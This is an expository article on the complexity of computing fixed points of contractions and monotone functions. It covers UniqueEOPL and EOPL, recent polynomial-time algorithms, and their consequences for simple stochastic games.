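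Banach's classical method is to apply F repeatedly. Each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by at most 1 − γ, so about (1/γ)·ln(1/ε) steps are enough to shrink that distance by a factor of ε. For γ = 1/2, a hundred steps give about 30 correct decimal digits. But a circuit's constants are written in binary, so γ can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the method may then take more than 10³⁰ steps.

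With two inputs, binary search works again if we nest one search inside another. Write F = (F₁, F₂). For each fixed y, the function x ↦ F₁(x, y) is a contraction with one input, so it has a single fixed point x(y), which the one-input algorithm finds exactly. When y changes to y′, the contraction property gives

|x(y) − x(y′)| ≤ (1 − γ)·max(|x(y) − x(y′)|, |y − y′|).

The maximum cannot be |x(y) − x(y′)| unless both sides are 0, so x(y) changes by less than y does. Therefore y ↦ F₂(x(y), y) is also a contraction with one input, and a second binary search finds its fixed point. But for an arbitrary F, x ↦ F₁(x, y) can have several fixed points, which may appear and vanish as y changes, so the outer search has no continuous function to use.

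With d inputs, d nested searches take about (log 1/ε)ᵈ evaluations, which is polynomial for any fixed d. Shellman and Sikorski obtained this bound, and *Quadratic Speedup for Computing Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) roughly halves the exponent.

### Paths with a potential

Contractions also belong to smaller classes than PPAD, which Fearnley, Gordon, Mehta and Savani defined by adding a potential to End-of-Line. In End-of-Potential-Line, a third circuit V gives each node a whole number, and the known end has V = 0. A solution is either

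- an end of a path other than the known one, or
- an edge from u to v with V(v) ≤ V(u), which shows that the potential fails to increase.

EOPL is the class of search problems that reduce to End of Potential Line. If the potential always increases, there are no cycles, and we can start at any node of any path and climb to a solution. EOPL problems therefore also belong to PLS, the class of problems solvable by improving a candidate until no neighbouring candidate is better. Göös and colleagues proved in 2022 that EOPL contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS.

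Even with the potential, the search can still be slow, because the path can have exponentially many nodes. Binary search would find the end if we could jump to the node with a given potential, but the circuits provide no way to do that.

UniqueEOPL is a subclass of EOPL in which there should be only one path. Its defining problem also accepts as a solution any proof that a second path exists. One such proof is a pair of different non-isolated nodes x and y where V(y), the potential of y, equals V(x) or lies strictly between V(x) and the potential of x's successor. No such pair can exist on a single path with increasing potential. If there is no proof of a second path and the potential always increases, the problem has exactly one solution.

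Fearnley and his co-authors proved that finding the fixed point of a piecewise-linear contraction is in UniqueEOPL. With two inputs, the path runs through the rows of a suitable fine grid:

1. Start at the left end of the bottom row.
2. Move right for as long as F₁ pushes the point to the right.
3. If F₂ pushes the resulting point up, continue from the left end of the next row. Otherwise, stop.

The potential is the number of points in the rows below plus the position in the current row. Each row has only one place where F₁ stops pushing right, so there is only one path. Each node's name also records where the path left the row below, so that the path can be followed backwards from the left end of a row. With more inputs, the construction nests in the same way as the binary searches.

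### Contractions with many inputs

The number of evaluations that nested searches need grows exponentially with the number of inputs d, but Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed that about d·log(1/(εγ)) evaluations are enough. As *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) explains, their algorithm tracks the points that could still be the fixed point. It evaluates F at a carefully chosen point and stops if this is a weak ε-fixed point. Otherwise, the value of F there rules out at least half of the remaining volume. A small cube around the true fixed point, with width proportional to εγ, always remains, so the volume can only halve about d·log(1/(εγ)) times.

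This was not yet a fast algorithm, because choosing the points took exponential time. The difficulty is that each evaluation gives reliable information about only one coordinate, and we don't know which one. Let x* be the fixed point, and let i be the coordinate in which x is farthest from it. F brings that coordinate closer to x*ᵢ, so Fᵢ(x) − xᵢ has the right sign, but the signs for the other coordinates can be wrong. For example, if x* = (0.5, 0.5) and x = (0.1, 0.4), then F₁(x) must be above 0.1, but F₂(x) may be below 0.4 even though x*₂ is above it.

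Three results in 2026 reduced the total running time:

| Result | Running time for an approximate fixed point |
|---|---|
| Feodorov and Haslebacher | (log 1/ε) to the power O(√d·log d) |
| Soleymani and Farina, October | (log 1/ε) to the power O(log² d) |
| Lu, Xiao and Fang, November | Polynomial in d and log 1/ε |

Soleymani and Farina keep a cube that contains the fixed point and shrink all its sides by an eighth in each round. For each coordinate, they choose which of two opposite faces to move inwards. If the fixed point is near one face, they must move the other, and if it is not near either, both choices are safe. They choose by solving smaller problems with half as many inputs. Each answer is reliable only if the fixed point is extremely close to a face, so they combine many such answers by weighted majority vote.

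Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, adapted a search method from an OpenAI preprint on linear programming. The method assigns weights to exponentially many guesses about a few coordinates of the fixed point, grouping guesses that behave alike so that it doesn't have to track each one. It uses the weights to choose where to evaluate F, then adjusts them according to the resulting signs. The search must succeed because the total weight never grows, and a failed search would give the correct guesses more than that total. The proven bound on the number of evaluations grows like d⁶⁰, which is polynomial but too large to be useful in practice.

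The result also covers functions with γ = 0, which never increase distances but may preserve them. For such a function F, the method uses (1 − ε/2)F, which is a contraction. F moves the fixed point of this new function by at most ε/2.

For a Linear-FIXP circuit, we can choose ε small enough that the linear program turns the approximation into an exact fixed point. We can therefore find an exact fixed point in polynomial time if F never increases the distance |x − y| between two points, however many inputs F has.

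### Simple stochastic games

This result also settles a problem about simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon studied in 1992. In these games, two players, Max and Min, move a token around a graph. Each node belongs to Max, to Min or to chance. Max wants the token to reach a target, and Min wants to prevent this. The value of a node is the probability that the token reaches the target from there when both play optimally.

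Here is a game with three nodes, a target of value 1 and a sink of value 0:

| Node | Who moves | Next position | Equation for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Max | b or c | a = max(b, c) |
| b | Min | a or the target | b = min(a, 1) |
| c | Chance | The target or the sink, with probability 1/2 each | c = (1 + 0)/2 |

The values are a fixed point of a circuit with a max gate, a min gate and an averaging gate, but this circuit has many others. The equations give c = 1/2 and b = a, so a = max(a, 1/2), and any a from 1/2 to 1 gives a fixed point. The true value of a is 1/2. If Max moves to b, Min sends the token back, and if this repeats forever, the token never reaches the target, so Max should move to c.

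The stopping version removes the false solutions. After every move, the game ends with a small probability δ, in which case Max loses. This multiplies the right-hand side of every equation by 1 − δ. A maximum, minimum or average changes by at most the largest change in its inputs, so the new function is a contraction with γ = δ and has exactly one fixed point. For δ = 1/10, the fixed point is a = 0.405, b = 0.3645 and c = 0.45. As δ approaches 0, all three values approach 1/2.

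A δ with polynomially many bits is small enough to recover the exact values of the original game, so we can find them by finding the unique fixed point of a Linear-FIXP circuit. This fixed point is a list of short fractions, and anyone who has it can check whether a node's value is at least 1/2. Both "yes" and "no" answers therefore have short proofs, so this question is in both NP and co-NP.

Because δ may be exponentially small, applying the function repeatedly can be very slow, and for decades nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm. Soleymani and Farina solved these games in quasi-polynomial time and pointed out that a polynomial-time algorithm for contractions would solve them in polynomial time. Lu and colleagues gave such an algorithm a month later. By the known reduction, it solves these games in polynomial time, though they do not say so themselves. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture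 Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among that month's major results.

The consequence also applies to stochastic mean-payoff games, in which every move has a reward and the players compete over the long-run average reward. According to *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (2024), solving these games reduces to deciding whether a node in a stopping simple stochastic game has value at least 1/2.

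In their main theorem, Lu and colleagues show that mean-payoff games with any fixed number k of chance nodes can be solved in strongly polynomial time, a stricter standard under which the number of arithmetic operations must not depend on the size of the rewards and probabilities. Their bound is N to the power O(2ᵏ), where N measures the size of the graph.

### Games whose equilibria form a convex set

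Mehta's low-rank construction turns the circuit for a stopping game into a bimatrix game (A, B) in which the first player has only one equilibrium strategy, x. Solving the bimatrix game is at least as hard as solving the stopping game, even though the bimatrix game's equilibria form a convex set.

The set is convex because, with x fixed, the necessary and sufficient conditions for a strategy y to form an equilibrium with x are linear equations and inequalities in y. The strategy y must give probability 0 to every action that is not a best reply to x, and every action with positive probability in x must have a payoff equal to the largest entry of Ay. Any weighted average of two strategies that meet these conditions also meets them.

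When Mehta wrote in 2014, this result was evidence that bimatrix games with convex sets of equilibria are hard. It no longer is, because simple stochastic games now have a polynomial-time algorithm.

There is still good reason to think that such games are hard, even when they have only one equilibrium. The construction of Kontogiannis and colleagues for equilibria of index +1 turns an End-of-Line graph with a single path into a bimatrix game with a single equilibrium. A single equilibrium is a convex set, so a polynomial-time algorithm for games with convex sets of equilibria would solve every End-of-Line instance with a single path, including those that UniqueEOPL is designed to capture.

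### Monotone functions

F is monotone if increasing some of its inputs never decreases any output. All circuits without negative scaling constants, including those for simple stochastic games, are monotone. By Tarski's theorem, monotone functions have fixed points even if they are not continuous.

Monotonicity helps because one evaluation can confine the search to a smaller box. Suppose F(z) ≥ z in every coordinate. Then F(w) ≥ F(z) ≥ z for any w ≥ z, so F maps the box of points above z to itself, and this box contains a fixed point. Similarly, if F(z) ≤ z, the box below z contains a fixed point.

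With two inputs, we choose y halfway up the current box and use binary search to find an x with F₁(x, y) = x. If F₂(x, y) ≥ y, we continue in the box above (x, y). Otherwise, we continue in the box below it. Each round halves the box's height. Nested searches of this kind take polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs, and the linear program makes the result exact, as before.

With many inputs, we can start at the corner where every coordinate is 0 and apply F repeatedly. No coordinate decreases, so the sum of the coordinates is a potential. On a fine grid, with outputs rounded down, this process must reach a fixed point of the rounded function, and F moves that point by less than one grid step. The process can take exponentially many steps, but this argument shows that the problem is in PLS. Etessami, Papadimitriou, Rubinstein and Yannakakis proved that the problem is also in PPAD,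 so it is in EOPL.

No algorithm that only evaluates the function can find a fixed point of every monotone function in polynomial time. Soleymani and Farina report that a function with d inputs, on a grid with n points along each side, can require (log n) to the power Ω(log d) evaluations. This lower bound holds even for randomized algorithms and functions with a single fixed point. The best upper bound they report, 5ᵈ·(log n) to the power ⌈log d⌉, is exponential in d. An algorithm that reads the circuit might still do better.

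### Which properties are enough?

For contractions, the answer can depend on how we measure distance. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓₚ-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) gives a polynomial algorithm for the distance

(|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d − y_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

when p is an even integer. The case p = 2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, for which a polynomial algorithm was already known. For p = 1, where the distance is the sum of the differences, the best algorithms that Soleymani and Farina list take exponential time in the number of inputs. If the input can define its own distance, finding the fixed point of a general contraction is complete for CLS, a class that turned out to equal EOPL.

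The table shows what each property implies for Linear-FIXP circuits with at least two inputs. Membership in a subclass of PPAD is a weaker result than a polynomial-time algorithm, because UniqueEOPL and EOPL may contain hard problems.

| Property of F | Fixed number of inputs | Any number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No special property | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Unique fixed point | At least as hard as End-of-Line with a single path | At least as hard as End-of-Line with a single path |
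| Monotone | Polynomial time | In EOPL |
| Contraction, sum of differences | Polynomial time | In UniqueEOPL |
| Contraction, Euclidean distance | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Contraction, largest difference | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
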